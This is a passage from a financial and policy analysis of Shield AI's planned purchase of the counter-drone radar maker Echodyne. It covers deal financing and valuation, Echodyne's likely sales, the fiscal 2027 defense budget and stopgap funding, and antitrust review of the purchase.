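Some reports blur these differences. AiSeek's *Shield AI to acquire Echodyne in a $5.3 billion deal* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes the whole $2.5 billion as Series H financing from Blackstone and JPMorgan. Bishop and Cook (2026), in *Shield AI to buy Bill Gates-backed radar maker Echodyne in $5.3B deal*, correctly apply the $28.8 billion valuation to only $1 billion of the money. At that valuation, $1 billion buys about 3.5% of the company. If the whole $2.5 billion were Series H, new investors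 would own 8.7% and none of them would have a fixed claim.

Mixed financing like this has become common among defense startups. In August 2026, the missile maker Castelion announced a "$1 billion" Series C round that consisted of $800 million in shares and a $250 million credit line, according to HedgeCo Insights' *Castelion’s $1 Billion Series C Is $800 Million of Equity* (2026).

Stanciuc reported that Shield AI will get the $2.5 billion only if it completes the purchase. This protects the investors, who agreed to back the combined company. It also makes the $28.8 billion valuation provisional. If the purchase fell through, Shield AI's last completed funding round would be the one in March, which valued it at $12.7 billion.

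Stanciuc says Shield AI has raised $5.4 billion in equity "so far", but that figure probably includes $2 billion that is tied to the purchase and that the company has not yet received. A profile by the research firm Sacra gives a total of $1.4 billion up to late 2025, and the March financing raised that to $3.4 billion. The total reaches $5.4 billion only if it includes the Series H and Blackstone's new $1 billion.

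### How Shield AI could pay the other $2.3 billion

Even if all of the new money goes toward the price, Shield AI will need another $2.3 billion at closing. In Bipsiq's summary, the $4.8 billion is "paid and issued". Companies pay cash and issue shares, so the wording suggests a mix of the two, but the split is not public.

Shield AI probably can't cover the difference with its own cash. The March financing brought in $2 billion, and Blackstone's extra $250 million raises the total to $2.25 billion, slightly less than the difference. Shield AI used part of the March money to buy Aechelon and has promised $200 million of its own for X-BAT. Its staff has also more than doubled in a year, to nearly 2,300, according to Stanciuc.

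The company's other plans also suggest that it does not have $2.3 billion to spare. On November 3, two days before the announcement, Steele said that Shield AI planned to raise more than $1 billion, probably in early 2027, to support production of its X-BAT jet. Sacra, which reported his remarks, also cites a company estimate that the jet needs about $1 billion to reach operational use.

Steele may have been referring to the Series H, since its size and expected timing are about right. If so, some of the $2.5 billion could go to X-BAT, and Shield AI would have to pay for more of Echodyne with shares. But Stanciuc and GeekWire both describe the financing as money for the purchase, so a separate round for X-BAT seems more likely.

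If Shield AI pays the full $2.3 billion in shares, those shares will make up 48% of the closing payment to Echodyne's owners. The owners will then hold about 8% of Shield AI if the $28.8 billion valuation includes their shares. They may not be able to sell soon, because Shield AI is not publicly traded.

The contract must also specify what happens if Shield AI's value changes before closing. If the number of shares is fixed, a 25% fall would cut the sellers' $2.3 billion to about $1.7 billion. If the dollar amount is fixed, Shield AI would have to issue a third more shares after the same fall, and its existing owners would bear the loss. Neither company has said which method the contract uses.

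### Does the $28.8 billion include Echodyne?

The $28.8 billion valuation almost certainly includes Echodyne. The Series H investors will pay only if the purchase closes, so they must have set their price with the radar business in mind. It is less clear whether the valuation counts the shares that Shield AI may issue to Echodyne's owners.

A post-money valuation includes the value of the new shares, which must be subtracted to calculate the existing shareholders' gain. The table assumes that Shield AI issues $2.3 billion of shares for Echodyne.

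| | New Echodyne shares counted in the $28.8 billion | New Echodyne shares added on top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Series H investors | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Echodyne's owners | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Existing shareholders | $25.5 billion | $27.8 billion |
| Total | $28.8 billion | $31.1 billion |
| Existing shareholders' gain since March | 101% | 119% |

Shield AI's valuation rose 127%, from $12.7 billion to $28.8 billion. Excluding the new shares, the rise was between 101% and 119%, so investors roughly doubled their valuation of the existing business. Subtracting the full $5.3 billion purchase price would leave $23.5 billion and understate the rise at 85%, because the lenders and Blackstone are expected to pay $1.5 billion of that price and have separate claims for it. Shield AI may also have used some shares to buy Aechelon in June, which would make the gain slightly smaller.

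Some of the increase came before the Echodyne agreement. In September, Shield AI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $20 billion, according to The Information's *Defense Startup Shield AI in Talks for Valuation*. If the existing shareholders' part is now $25.5 billion, it is up to 28% more than that, and less if the valuation discussed in September was above $20 billion.

Existing investors set the new price. Bipsiq names seven participants in the Series H. Six of them, including both leaders, also appear in Shield AI's March announcement, and the seventh, Center15 Capital, may have been among the "others" in that announcement. Existing investors know the company well and are putting money in, but a higher valuation also makes their earlier shares look more valuable. A round led by a new investor would have been stronger evidence that Shield AI is worth $28.8 billion. JPMorgan,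 a shareholder, has an additional interest because it is also the arranger of the loan.

### What Echodyne's sales might be

Buyers usually judge a price like this against yearly revenue, but Echodyne is private and does not publish its sales. If Shield AI paid 10 times yearly sales, Echodyne's sales would be $530 million, and at 20 times they would be $265 million. The Pentagon's $250 million contract could bring in at most about $83 million a year, and $5.3 billion is 64 times that.

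Frankenberg, Echodyne's CEO, told Ruitenberg (2026) that the company's small radars cost about $40,000 a panel and its larger ones, the size of a carry-on suitcase, about $160,000 (*In 'red hot' counter-drone market, Echodyne CEO sees radar demand boom*). The higher price is presumably for EchoShield. The new plant is supposed to increase capacity tenfold, to 30,000 panels a year, which implies that Echodyne could previously make about 3,000. Frankenberg said in June that the company was shipping radars as fast as it could make them.

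| Yearly sales | $5.3 billion as a multiple of sales | Small panels needed | Large panels needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $83 million | 64 | 2,100 | 520 |
| $120 million | 44 | 3,000 | 750 |
| $265 million | 20 | 6,600 | 1,700 |
| $480 million | 11 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| $530 million | 10 | 13,300 | 3,300 |

With a capacity of 3,000 panels, Echodyne's sales would have been between $120 million, if every panel was small, and $480 million, if every panel was large. So it probably could not have reached $530 million before the new plant opened. An even mix would have brought in $300 million, which makes the price about 18 times sales.

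Even $300 million in revenue may be too high an estimate. Companies that build Echodyne's radars into their own products probably get discounts. Echodyne also had only 260 employees in July, so $300 million would be more than $1.1 million per employee, compared with about $250,000 at Shield AI in 2025. A radar company that buys most of its components from suppliers can sell more per employee than a company developing a fighter jet, but a fourfold difference would be large.

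Shield AI's valuation is even higher relative to sales. Existing shareholders' $25.5 billion stake is 47 times the $540 million in sales forecast for 2026, although that forecast excludes Aechelon. If Shield AI is overvalued, the shares Echodyne's owners receive are worth less than their price in the deal, and the purchase really costs less than $5.3 billion.

### Other purchases of counter-drone companies

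Echodyne's price is about six times that of DZYNE Technologies, which Ondas bought for $875.8 million in July 2026. DZYNE has a wider range of products. It makes long-endurance autonomous aircraft as well as counter-drone systems, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Ondas Acquires DZYNE Technologies in $875.8M Deal* (2026). Without DZYNE's sales figures, the comparison is little help in judging which buyer got the better bargain.

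AeroVironment's purchase of BlueHalo, completed in May 2025 for about $4.1 billion in shares, is a better comparison because it was larger. BlueHalo made laser weapons, satellite communications equipment and the Titan detection system that JIATF-401 later ordered. Its sales were roughly $900 million a year, so AeroVironment paid four to five times annual sales.

At BlueHalo's price-to-sales multiple, Echodyne would need about $1.2 billion in yearly sales to be worth $5.3 billion. The new Woodinville plant would bring in that much if it made 30,000 small panels a year and sold them all at $40,000 each. Shield AI is therefore paying roughly as if the plant were already running at full capacity.

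Some difference between the two multiples is reasonable. BlueHalo did a lot of government research and engineering, and that kind of work tends to grow slowly and earn modest profits. A radar maker with a popular standard product can grow much faster, and each additional panel may be quite profitable. Investors had also become more enthusiastic about defense companies by late 2026. Castelion, for example, was valued at $13 billion that August with just over $500 million of military contracts from the previous 18 months, even though its first missile still needed flight testing and certification.

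### The forecast of tenfold demand

Frankenberg told Ruitenberg that demand for affordable short-range radars could grow tenfold by 2030. From 2026 that leaves four years, and growing tenfold in four years takes about 78% a year, since 1.78 multiplied by itself four times is about 10. If demand were 100 panels in 2026, it would have to be:

- 178 in 2027
- 316 in 2028
- 562 in 2029
- 1,000 in 2030

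Frankenberg also said the market now takes tens of thousands of panels a year and will probably reach hundreds of thousands by 2030. He hedged the forecast, and he has a commercial interest in it because he runs a company that sells these radars and had just built a factory for them.

The forecast also covers the whole market, not Echodyne alone. If the market and Echodyne's capacity both grow tenfold, Echodyne only keeps its current share. To gain share, it would need more factories. It is considering one in Europe, where governments want more local production, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *US radar maker Echodyne mulls European production as drone warfare fuels demand*. Frankenberg described the Washington plant as a blueprint for others, because the company now knows which machines and how many workers it needs.

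If prices fall, revenue will grow more slowly than the number of panels sold. Frankenberg's argument for Echodyne is that armies need huge numbers of cheap radars, but a customer ordering thousands will expect a discount. If the number of panels grew tenfold while the average price halved, revenue would grow fivefold, or about 50% a year.

A simple calculation shows how much growth the price requires. It starts from 2026 sales of $300 million and assumes that Echodyne will be worth five times its sales in 2030, slightly more than BlueHalo's multiple. It leaves out profits before then and the cost of more factories.

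| Sales growth per year | Sales in 2030 | Value in 2030 | Yearly return on $5.3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $0.86 billion | $4.3 billion | −5% |
| 58% | $1.9 billion | $9.3 billion | 15% |
| 78% | $3.0 billion | $15 billion | 30% |

Even if Echodyne's sales grew 30% a year, which is fast for a manufacturer, Shield AI would lose money on the purchase. Sales would have to grow almost 60% a year for Shield AI to earn 15%, a reasonable return for a risky investment. That means most of the growth Frankenberg forecast would have to happen, though not all of it. If current sales are closer to $120 million, even tenfold growth would bring them to only $1.2 billion in 2030. Echodyne would then be worth $6 billion at the same multiple, a return of about 3% a year.

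### The case for the price and the case against it

Steele justifies the purchase partly as a way to reach new customers. All of Shield AI's end users so far have been governments, and Steele told Bloomberg that Echodyne was the company's first step into hardware it could also sell outside the military. Steele gave the Super Bowl and FIFA events as examples of places that would need protection from drones, according to Stanciuc. The purchase also fits the company's aim of entering different areas of unmanned systems, as Fletcher (2026) reported in *Shield AI to acquire radar maker Echodyne to bust drones*.

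Civilian sales may take longer than Steele suggests, because stadiums have limited security budgets and airports are slow to buy. For the next few years, Echodyne's sales will probably depend much more on the armed forces and their suppliers.

The buyers' best argument is that Echodyne doesn't have to guess which counter-drone system will win, because its radars are already part of so many of them. Its staff counted at least 29 stands displaying systems with Echodyne radars at the Eurosatory arms fair in June. Bipsiq, citing the companies, reports that the radars are used in hundreds of systems in more than 40 countries. Those figures count types of system and places of use, not radars sold, so some of the systems may have had few buyers.

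Trust Automation's mobile version of the Air Force's SUADS base-defense system, for example, carries up to four EchoShields, according to *Echodyne announced as primary radar system for Trust Automation's RD-SUADS* (Rozouvan, 2026). At $160,000 each, four radars would cost $640,000, so 100 systems would bring Echodyne up to $64 million. In September the Norwegian company Kongsberg chose Echodyne's radars for its Protector RS4 and RS6 remote weapon stations, which let a crew fire a gun from inside a vehicle. Frankenberg told Adamowski that these stations weren't originally designed to counter drones and that the radar would make them effective at it. If it does, every army that already owns the stations could buy the radar.

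Price is another advantage. Frankenberg told Ruitenberg that radars from RTX, SRC and Thales cost $500,000 to $1 million per face, three to six times as much as Echodyne's larger panel. Covering the whole horizon takes four panels, which would cost $640,000 from Echodyne and $2 million to $4 million from the others. These figures for rivals' prices come from a competitor, and the more expensive radars may well have longer range. But the gap is wide enough that Echodyne could give large discounts, and a base that needs coverage from several hills could buy several Echodyne sets for the price of one from a rival.

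Skeptics' strongest evidence that $5.3 billion is too much is the small size of the public orders. The full $250 million Pentagon contract would pay for about 1,560 large panels over three years, or 520 a year, which is less than 2% of the new plant's capacity. If the government bought only small panels, the contract would use about 7%. JIATF-401 had obligated only about $50 million across all ten of its September contracts when it announced them. The plant therefore depends on customers whose orders are not public, and on some customers that may not exist yet.

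High demand also attracts competitors. Ruitenberg names Blighter and Robin Radar as other makers of relatively small, affordable radars that have benefited from it. If sales of hundreds of thousands of panels a year are a realistic prospect, large defense companies have a strong reason to develop cheaper models. Echodyne's patents protect its method of steering the beam, but customers who need to find drones will accept another method if the price and performance are right.

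Shield AI's forecasting record is another reason for caution. Mathews reported that the company missed its 2025 revenue target by about a quarter. Its 2026 forecast requires growth of more than 80%. The company blames the V-BAT accident for the 2025 miss. If that is right, a fast-growing defense company can miss a forecast for reasons unrelated to demand.

On the public figures, the skeptics have the better argument about the price, though the buyers are more convincing about the product. Echodyne sells a cheap radar that many other companies have chosen, and its market is growing quickly, but the price already reflects several years of that growth. Shield AI presumably saw Echodyne's accounts and order book before signing. A large backlog of orders could justify the price, but nobody outside the two companies and their investors can check whether one exists.

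### The fall in AI shares on November 5

The announcement came on a day when technology shares fell sharply. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

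Most of these worries have little to do with radars, since a delayed data center doesn't reduce an army's need for them. Shield AI's valuation didn't move that day because its shares aren't publicly traded. Disruptive, Innovation X and the others had presumably agreed on their price before the market opened.

But falls in the stock market eventually affect private valuations too. If investors reduced Shield AI's value by the same 12% that the Nasdaq had lost since October, $28.8 billion would become about $25.3 billion, and the $2.3 billion of shares for Echodyne's owners would become about $2 billion. The worry about financing matters most for Shield AI, which relies on investors to pay for its acquisitions and X-BAT. If Steele goes ahead with another round of more than $1 billion in early 2027, new investors will be able to compare his asking price with the value of listed technology and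 defense companies at that time.

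## November–December 2026: the midterm elections and the defense budget

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026, but Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027. After that, President Trump can still veto what Democrats pass, so the two parties will have to agree on a defense budget.

Shield AI and Echodyne announced their agreement two days after the midterm elections. There is no public evidence that the result prompted the purchase or changed its terms. Shield AI was already discussing a new funding round in September, and companies don't negotiate a purchase of this size in two days. The result still matters to both companies because the Pentagon had asked for its largest budget ever, and Republicans had planned to pass almost a quarter of it without Democratic votes. By November 6, Williams (2026), in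 *Defense Business Brief*, had discussed how the defense industry would fare under a Democratic Congress.

### The $1.5 trillion request

The administration asked for $1.5 trillion for national defense in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The White House (2026) put the increase over fiscal 2026 at 42%. The Pentagon would get $1.45 trillion of the request, according to the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), and most of the rest would pay for nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy.

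About $1.15 trillion of the request was to come from regular appropriations, which normally need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democratic support. The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, an August analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, says the White House wanted to use reconciliation to fund its own priorities without agreeing to matching increases in domestic programs.

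| Bill | Amount requested | Before the election | Early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular appropriations | $1.15 trillion | A House committee had approved the main defense bill; a stopgap law ran to December 11 | Senate appropriators have published a draft; another stopgap is likely |
| Party-line reconciliation bill | $350 billion | The House had backed a plan with $60 billion for defense; the Senate had postponed its vote | The White House has given up on it |
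| Extra money for the Iran war and other needs | $67 billion for the Pentagon | Democrats opposed it | The Pentagon wants $45 billion for munitions in a year-end deal |
| National Defense Authorization Act | Sets policy, supplies no money | The House had passed it 216–212; Senate Democrats had blocked theirs | Negotiators are close to a deal |

Well before the election, the House and Senate plans each provided only $60 billion of the $350 billion request, leaving $290 billion without a bill. According to CSIS, Republicans were divided: some senators feared a difficult vote before the midterms, others thought $60 billion was too little, and budget hawks objected that the spending was not paid for. The plan was therefore already failing when the Democratic victory ended it.

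Republicans acknowledged this within weeks. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller bill might still cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, still hopes to reach $1.5 trillion, but "in two chunks," according to Rosenberg's *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (2026). He wants to agree the first with Democrats before the end of the year and pass the second in 2027. Democrats will control the House and Senate from January, so the second would need their support.

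### Shield AI has more to lose than Echodyne

The request included about $75 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons. Pentagon officials split this into $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, and $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The previous year, they requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment. They did not say how much of the $21 billion was for counter-drone equipment, so the two requests are hard to compare.

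Nearly all the autonomy money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon team that tests drones and the software that controls them. Its budget was to rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget, according to the military news site SOFX, and the other $53.6 billion depended on Congress passing the reconciliation bill.

The Senate's draft adds $3 billion for the group in regular funding, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, the group would get $4 billion, which is about 7% of the $54.6 billion request but almost 18 times its 2026 budget. Makers of autonomy software, including Shield AI, could therefore be disappointed and still see their market grow very quickly. Investors who valued Shield AI at $28.8 billion after the election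 presumably knew that most of the requested money was doubtful.

Counter-drone equipment depended much less on the reconciliation bill. Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army plans to spend nearly $1 billion* reported that the Army requested $994 million to buy defenses against small drones, all of it in the regular budget. In fiscal 2026 the Army received $596 million, including $260 million from reconciliation. The increase is 67%, though Breaking Defense calls it "nearly double". Regular funding alone would almost triple, from $336 million to $994 million.

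Radar makers can compete for only some of this. The Army's largest item, $414 million, covers mobile equipment and sensors, and another $165 million is for defending fixed sites such as bases. Most of the rest is for lasers, interceptors and handheld devices. A third of the fixed-site money would buy about 340 of Echodyne's larger radar panels at $160,000 each, or about 1% of what the Woodinville plant could make in a year.

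AIAA's *DoD Seeks Expanded Investment in Counter-UAS Capabilities* (2026), quoting Defense Daily, reports that JIATF-401, the task force that holds Echodyne's contract, asked for more than $580 million for research and testing "and an unknown amount of procurement funding". The procurement money matters more to Echodyne because its radars are already in production. The Senate draft would help with procurement by adding $2 billion for the task force's work, spread across the military services.

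### Who would pay for the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also plans to bring its drone efforts together in an Autonomous Warfare Command. It aims for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 internal memo reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That is the first day of fiscal 2028, so a Democratic Congress will write the command's first full budget. Defense One reported in October that problems with funding and force organization could hinder the command.

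It also needs money before then to hire staff and set up offices. The Pentagon can move some people and funds from existing organizations, but a new headquarters is hard to build up while Congress holds spending at the previous year's level. If the command takes over DAWG's purchases, its budget for drones will also depend on whether that funding is $4 billion or $54.6 billion. The amount matters to Shield AI, which could sell the command both Hivemind and V-BATs. Echodyne's customers, by contrast, mostly defend against drones, and JIATF-401 has its own funding.

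### What a continuing resolution does to a new program

Congress had not passed a full-year defense budget by October 1. It instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that freezes Pentagon spending levels until December 11 (Hadley 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). This is normal, since by CSIS's count the Pentagon has started 21 of the last 27 fiscal years under a stopgap or in a shutdown. In fiscal 2025 it never got a regular budget.

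Under the freeze, the Army's counter-drone budget is based on last year's regular funding of $336 million, because a continuing resolution doesn't renew money from reconciliation. The Army gets a share of that sum roughly in proportion to the number of days the law covers. October 1 to December 11 is 72 days, about a fifth of a year, so the share is $66 million, compared with $196 million at the pace the Army requested.

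If Congress extends the freeze to March 19, as House Republicans propose, it will cover 170 days. The Army's share would be $157 million instead of $463 million. A full-year budget could make up the $306 million difference, but the Army would have only about six months to place the orders before the fiscal year ended. These sums are approximate because officials can spend somewhat faster or slower within the period.

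Under a stopgap law, the Army also can't start a program that had no funding last year or raise a production rate. If it bought 100 radars last year and now wants 300, it has to keep buying at the old rate, even if the factory has the capacity and the extra radars would be cheaper. Congress can lift either restriction for a particular program by writing an exception, called an anomaly, into the law.

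Domestic Shield received its first money in fiscal 2026, so the ban on new programs may not apply to it. The limits on spending and production rates probably matter more, because the program is supposed to grow quickly. Colonel Lindh of JIATF-401 told DefenseScoop that orders beyond the first $50 million under the September contracts were "contingent on CR and budget in Congress." A freeze until March 19 would also use up almost six of the 36 months in Echodyne's contract. If Echodyne's earn-out has an early deadline, slow orders could cost the company's owners part of that payment.

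Orders don't stop completely. The military normally has three years to commit equipment money from Congress, so it can still use what is left from earlier budgets. SRC's reported radar order in October came after the freeze began. The Pentagon also has money left from the 2025 reconciliation law, which provided about $157 billion for defense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the Pentagon had committed only half of that almost a year later. Some of the remainder could pay for counter-drone equipment, but Congress intended much of it for ships, missile defense and munitions.

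A shutdown would be worse for a supplier than a freeze. Without a new funding law, agencies have to suspend nonessential operations, and many of the officials who negotiate and sign orders would have to stay home. Factories could usually keep working on orders that were already funded. Trapnell (2026) noted in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that parts of the government had already shut down twice in 2026. The Department of Homeland Security, another buyer of counter-drone equipment, went without regular funding from February 14 to April 30.

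### What Democrats and Republicans want

The top Democrats on congressional committees usually become chairs when the majority changes, so their views now have more influence on the budget. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill, expects a final total closer to $1 trillion. That would be about $150 billion less than the regular part of the request and $500 billion less than the whole request. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona also called $1.5 trillion unrealistic.

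House Democrats object partly because the increase would displace other spending. According to Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, the main House defense bill would provide $1.072 trillion, $234 billion more than the year before, while Republicans cut domestic programs by almost $13 billion. The Democrats also criticize money for battleships and the lack of military aid for Ukraine. The Senate draft includes $750 million for Ukraine, which could matter to Echodyne because the company already supplies radars there.

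The war with Iran is the harder issue. Four senators, including Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, wrote on November 12 that any stopgap must bar the administration from using the money to continue the war. Duckworth has since led a proposal that would fund munitions but forbid offensive operations against Iran unless Congress approves them. Rosenberg reports that many Republicans are open to the idea, though some dislike the details and the White House may not accept it. Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, prefers a short extension and doesn't want to force a shutdown over the war.

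None of these objections is aimed at counter-drone equipment, but one could apply to it. Democratic senators complained about the Iran request that the Pentagon was asking for more money while it still had unspent money from 2025. A skeptical senator could make the same complaint about a counter-drone program whose contract ceilings far exceed its orders.

Republicans mainly respond that the military needs more money and steadier funding. Senate appropriators moved almost $69 billion that the White House had wanted through reconciliation into their regular bill. In their explanatory statement, they argue that one-time money gives companies too little reason to invest in production, because nobody knows whether it will come again. This matters to Echodyne because one-time money would run out, whereas orders can continue at the higher level if the extra $2 billion for JIATF-401 is in the regular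 2027 budget and Congress starts fiscal 2028 with another stopgap.

Republicans disagree about the next step. Senate leader John Thune wants to combine a stopgap spending bill with the defense policy bill, a farm bill and other measures before the end of the year. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, called that package "a mess" and wants a simple extension at current spending levels. That extension could be worse for counter-drone suppliers than anything Democrats have proposed, because it would hold spending on their programs at last year's level.

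### Would a smaller budget cut counter-drone spending?

The Senate draft totals $1.0727 trillion, almost exactly what the administration requested for the same bill. Within that total, the committee added about $92 billion for its priorities, including counter-drone technology, so it had to take about the same amount from other programs. The counter-drone increase has therefore already remained in place after one round of difficult trade-offs, at least among Republicans.

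The sums are also small by Pentagon standards. The Senate summary lists $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone systems, about 0.6% of the bill. Removing the $2 billion for JIATF-401 would cut the bill by less than 0.2%, and members of Congress who voted for the cut would have to defend it the next time a drone appeared over a base in their state. Both parties have also supported the policy behind the spending. The SAFER SKIES Act became law as part of a defense act, and defense acts have long passed with votes from both parties.

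The reason to worry is that much of the budget is hard to cut. The Senate draft provides $202.9 billion for military pay and benefits and $47.2 billion for additional munitions, much of it under multiyear contracts. The same committee warns that such contracts commit a growing share of the budget and make it harder to respond to new needs. If Congress cut $150 billion from the bill but protected those two items, everything else would shrink by an average of 18%. A cut of that size would reduce the task force's extra $2 billion to about $1.64 billion.

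That would still be a large sum for a task force that reported committing $608 million during the spring. But cuts are rarely spread evenly, and before the election, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* described the likely fallback as a hard choice between buying advanced weapons and buying cheaper drones and other autonomous systems. The Air Force has already favored missile defense at its bases. Of the $1.5 billion it requested to protect them, $1.4 billion was for stopping missiles and only $100 million was for stopping small drones, according to Defense Daily's *Nearly All of USAF’s $1.5 Billion FY 2027 Request*.

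Radar also competes with other counter-drone equipment for funding. The Senate draft adds $220 million for Army and Navy Coyote interceptors and $500 million for passive defenses against drones, which can include nets and hardened shelters. A commander with a fixed budget could buy aircraft shelters instead of another radar. Interceptors are less of a threat to Echodyne because they need radar too, though the Army's Coyotes use Raytheon's.

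One commentator expects defense spending to fall after this year. In the naval affairs blog post *So, the Defense Appropriations Bill Just Dropped*, CDR Salamander (2026) called the Senate draft the "high-water mark" for the rest of the decade unless a major war breaks out. If this is right, counter-drone programs could grow only by taking money from other programs, and Frankenberg's forecast of tenfold demand by 2030 would depend more on foreign and civilian customers.

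The counter-drone increase looks fairly likely to survive a smaller budget, because its supporters already fit it into a fixed total and it has no obvious opponents. A long funding freeze is a bigger risk to Echodyne than an 18% cut, which would still leave JIATF-401 with more than $1.6 billion in new money. A full-year stopgap without an exception would give the task force no new money.

### The decisions to watch

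The stopgap law expires on the night of Friday, December 11. As of December 7, the House and Senate had not agreed on what should follow it. House Republicans propose an extension to March 19, the White House has suggested March 31, and some Democrats want one ending in February, when they could use their new majorities to bargain. The White House has also asked for exceptions and additions, including more defense money and funds for the Golden Dome missile defense project. Trapnell doesn't mention counter-drone equipment in describing that list.

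| Date | What happens | What would help counter-drone suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 11, 2026 | The current stopgap expires | A new stopgap with an exception that lets JIATF-401 buy more |
| January 3, 2027 | The old Congress ends, and its unfinished bills lapse | Passage of the $2 billion before then, or a promise by Democrats to keep it |
| February 1, 2027 | The fiscal 2028 request is due, though presidents often send it late | A clear figure for JIATF-401's equipment purchases in the regular budget |
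| February or March 2027 | The next stopgap probably expires | A full-year budget for 2027 instead of another extension |
| October 1, 2027 | Fiscal 2028 begins | A regular budget, or a stopgap based on a higher 2027 level |

The Senate's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a committee draft dated November 15. If Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, the new Senate, with a Democratic majority, has to start again. Democrats could keep the $2 billion even if they cut the total budget. Dropping it or moving it to munitions would be the clearest evidence that a smaller budget means less money for counter-drone defense.

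The first orders after a full-year budget will be more informative than the budget itself. If JIATF-401 has its money by the end of March and Echodyne still has no large order by the summer, delays in Congress will no longer be a good explanation. Shield AI expects to complete the purchase in early 2027, so it may have to pay the $4.8 billion before it learns whether those orders will come, while the Pentagon is still operating under stopgap funding.

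## From announcement to closing: approval, rival customers and integration

Federal antitrust officials will mostly determine when Shield AI has to pay the $4.8 billion. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of most purchases worth more than about $134 million, then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing.

One of the two agencies takes the case. It reads the internal papers on competition that the companies have to submit, and it may call customers and rivals. If it lets the 30 days run out, the companies can close without formal approval. If it has doubts, it can send a second request, which demands far more documents and data. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have complied, and gathering the material usually takes months. If the agency still objects, it has to negotiate a settlement or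 ask a court to stop the purchase.

If Shield AI and Echodyne filed on November 20, for example, the first waiting period would end on December 21. Shield AI could then withdraw its filing and refile, a common way to give officials another 30 days, and still close in late January. A second request that took three months to answer would delay the earliest closing until about April 20.

The agencies keep filings confidential, so outsiders may not learn which of these is happening. Coverage of the agreement mentions no filing, objection or approval, but the companies may well have filed in November.

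Shield AI's last large purchase closed about three months after it was announced. In late March 2026, the company said it would buy the simulation company Aechelon, subject to customary regulatory approvals (ASDNews, *Shield AI to Acquire Software Simulation Company Aechelon*, 2026), and it completed the purchase on June 22 (Shield AI, 2026). On the same schedule, the Echodyne purchase would close around February 1. But officials have more to examine this time, because Echodyne costs more and supplies several of Shield AI's competitors.

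The Pentagon advises on defense mergers but can't veto them. Its industrial policy staff consult the military programs that buy from the two companies, then send a recommendation to the antitrust agency. The agency usually gives it a lot of weight, because the military is the main customer and would be harmed by any loss of competition. JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, wants more radars quickly, and Shield AI's money could help Echodyne make them. But the task force also wants sites to be able to combine equipment from different suppliers, which is harder if one supplier favors its own products.

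### Echodyne supplies Shield AI's competitors

Shield AI doesn't make radars, so the purchase wouldn't remove a competing radar from the market. Officials are more likely to worry about companies that would have to buy an important component from a competitor.

Anduril, which competes with Shield AI in drones and the software that flies them, has used Echodyne's radars in its surveillance towers. Northrop Grumman owns a minority stake in Echodyne and has agreed to build its radars into some Northrop products, beginning with counter-drone systems, according to Echodyne. In February 2026 the weapons supplier Moog agreed to develop and demonstrate low-altitude air defenses with Echodyne, as Cranny-Evans (2026) reported in *Moog and Echodyne partner on integrated weapon systems*.

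Several of these companies also partner with Shield AI. Northrop's Talon IQ test aircraft has flown with Hivemind, Shield AI's piloting software, according to Sacra's profile of Shield AI.

| Company | What it combines with Echodyne's radars | Relation to Shield AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anduril | Surveillance towers | Competitor; its YFQ-44A combat drone has flown with Hivemind |
| Northrop Grumman | Counter-drone systems | Competitor and partner |
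| DroneShield, Trust Automation | Complete counter-drone systems | Competitors if Shield AI sells complete systems |
| Moog | Weapon systems | Little obvious overlap |

An owner that wanted to hurt these companies could raise prices instead of refusing to sell to them. A large panel costs about $160,000, so a 10% increase would add $64,000 to a set of four. That is about 3% of the price of a $2 million counter-drone system, enough to lose a close competition.

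Late delivery could do more damage. Buyers can receive orders from the Pentagon's counter-drone marketplace in less than a month, so a company whose radars arrive six weeks late may lose the sale. It would also be hard to prove that the delay was deliberate while the factory is still increasing production.

Shield AI could also learn what its competitors are planning. If a company asks Echodyne to quote for 400 panels by June, anyone who sees the request can guess that the company is bidding to protect about 100 sites, and roughly when. Engineers who connect a radar to a new weapon also learn how the weapon works, often before its maker has announced it.

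### Why Shield AI might keep selling to everyone

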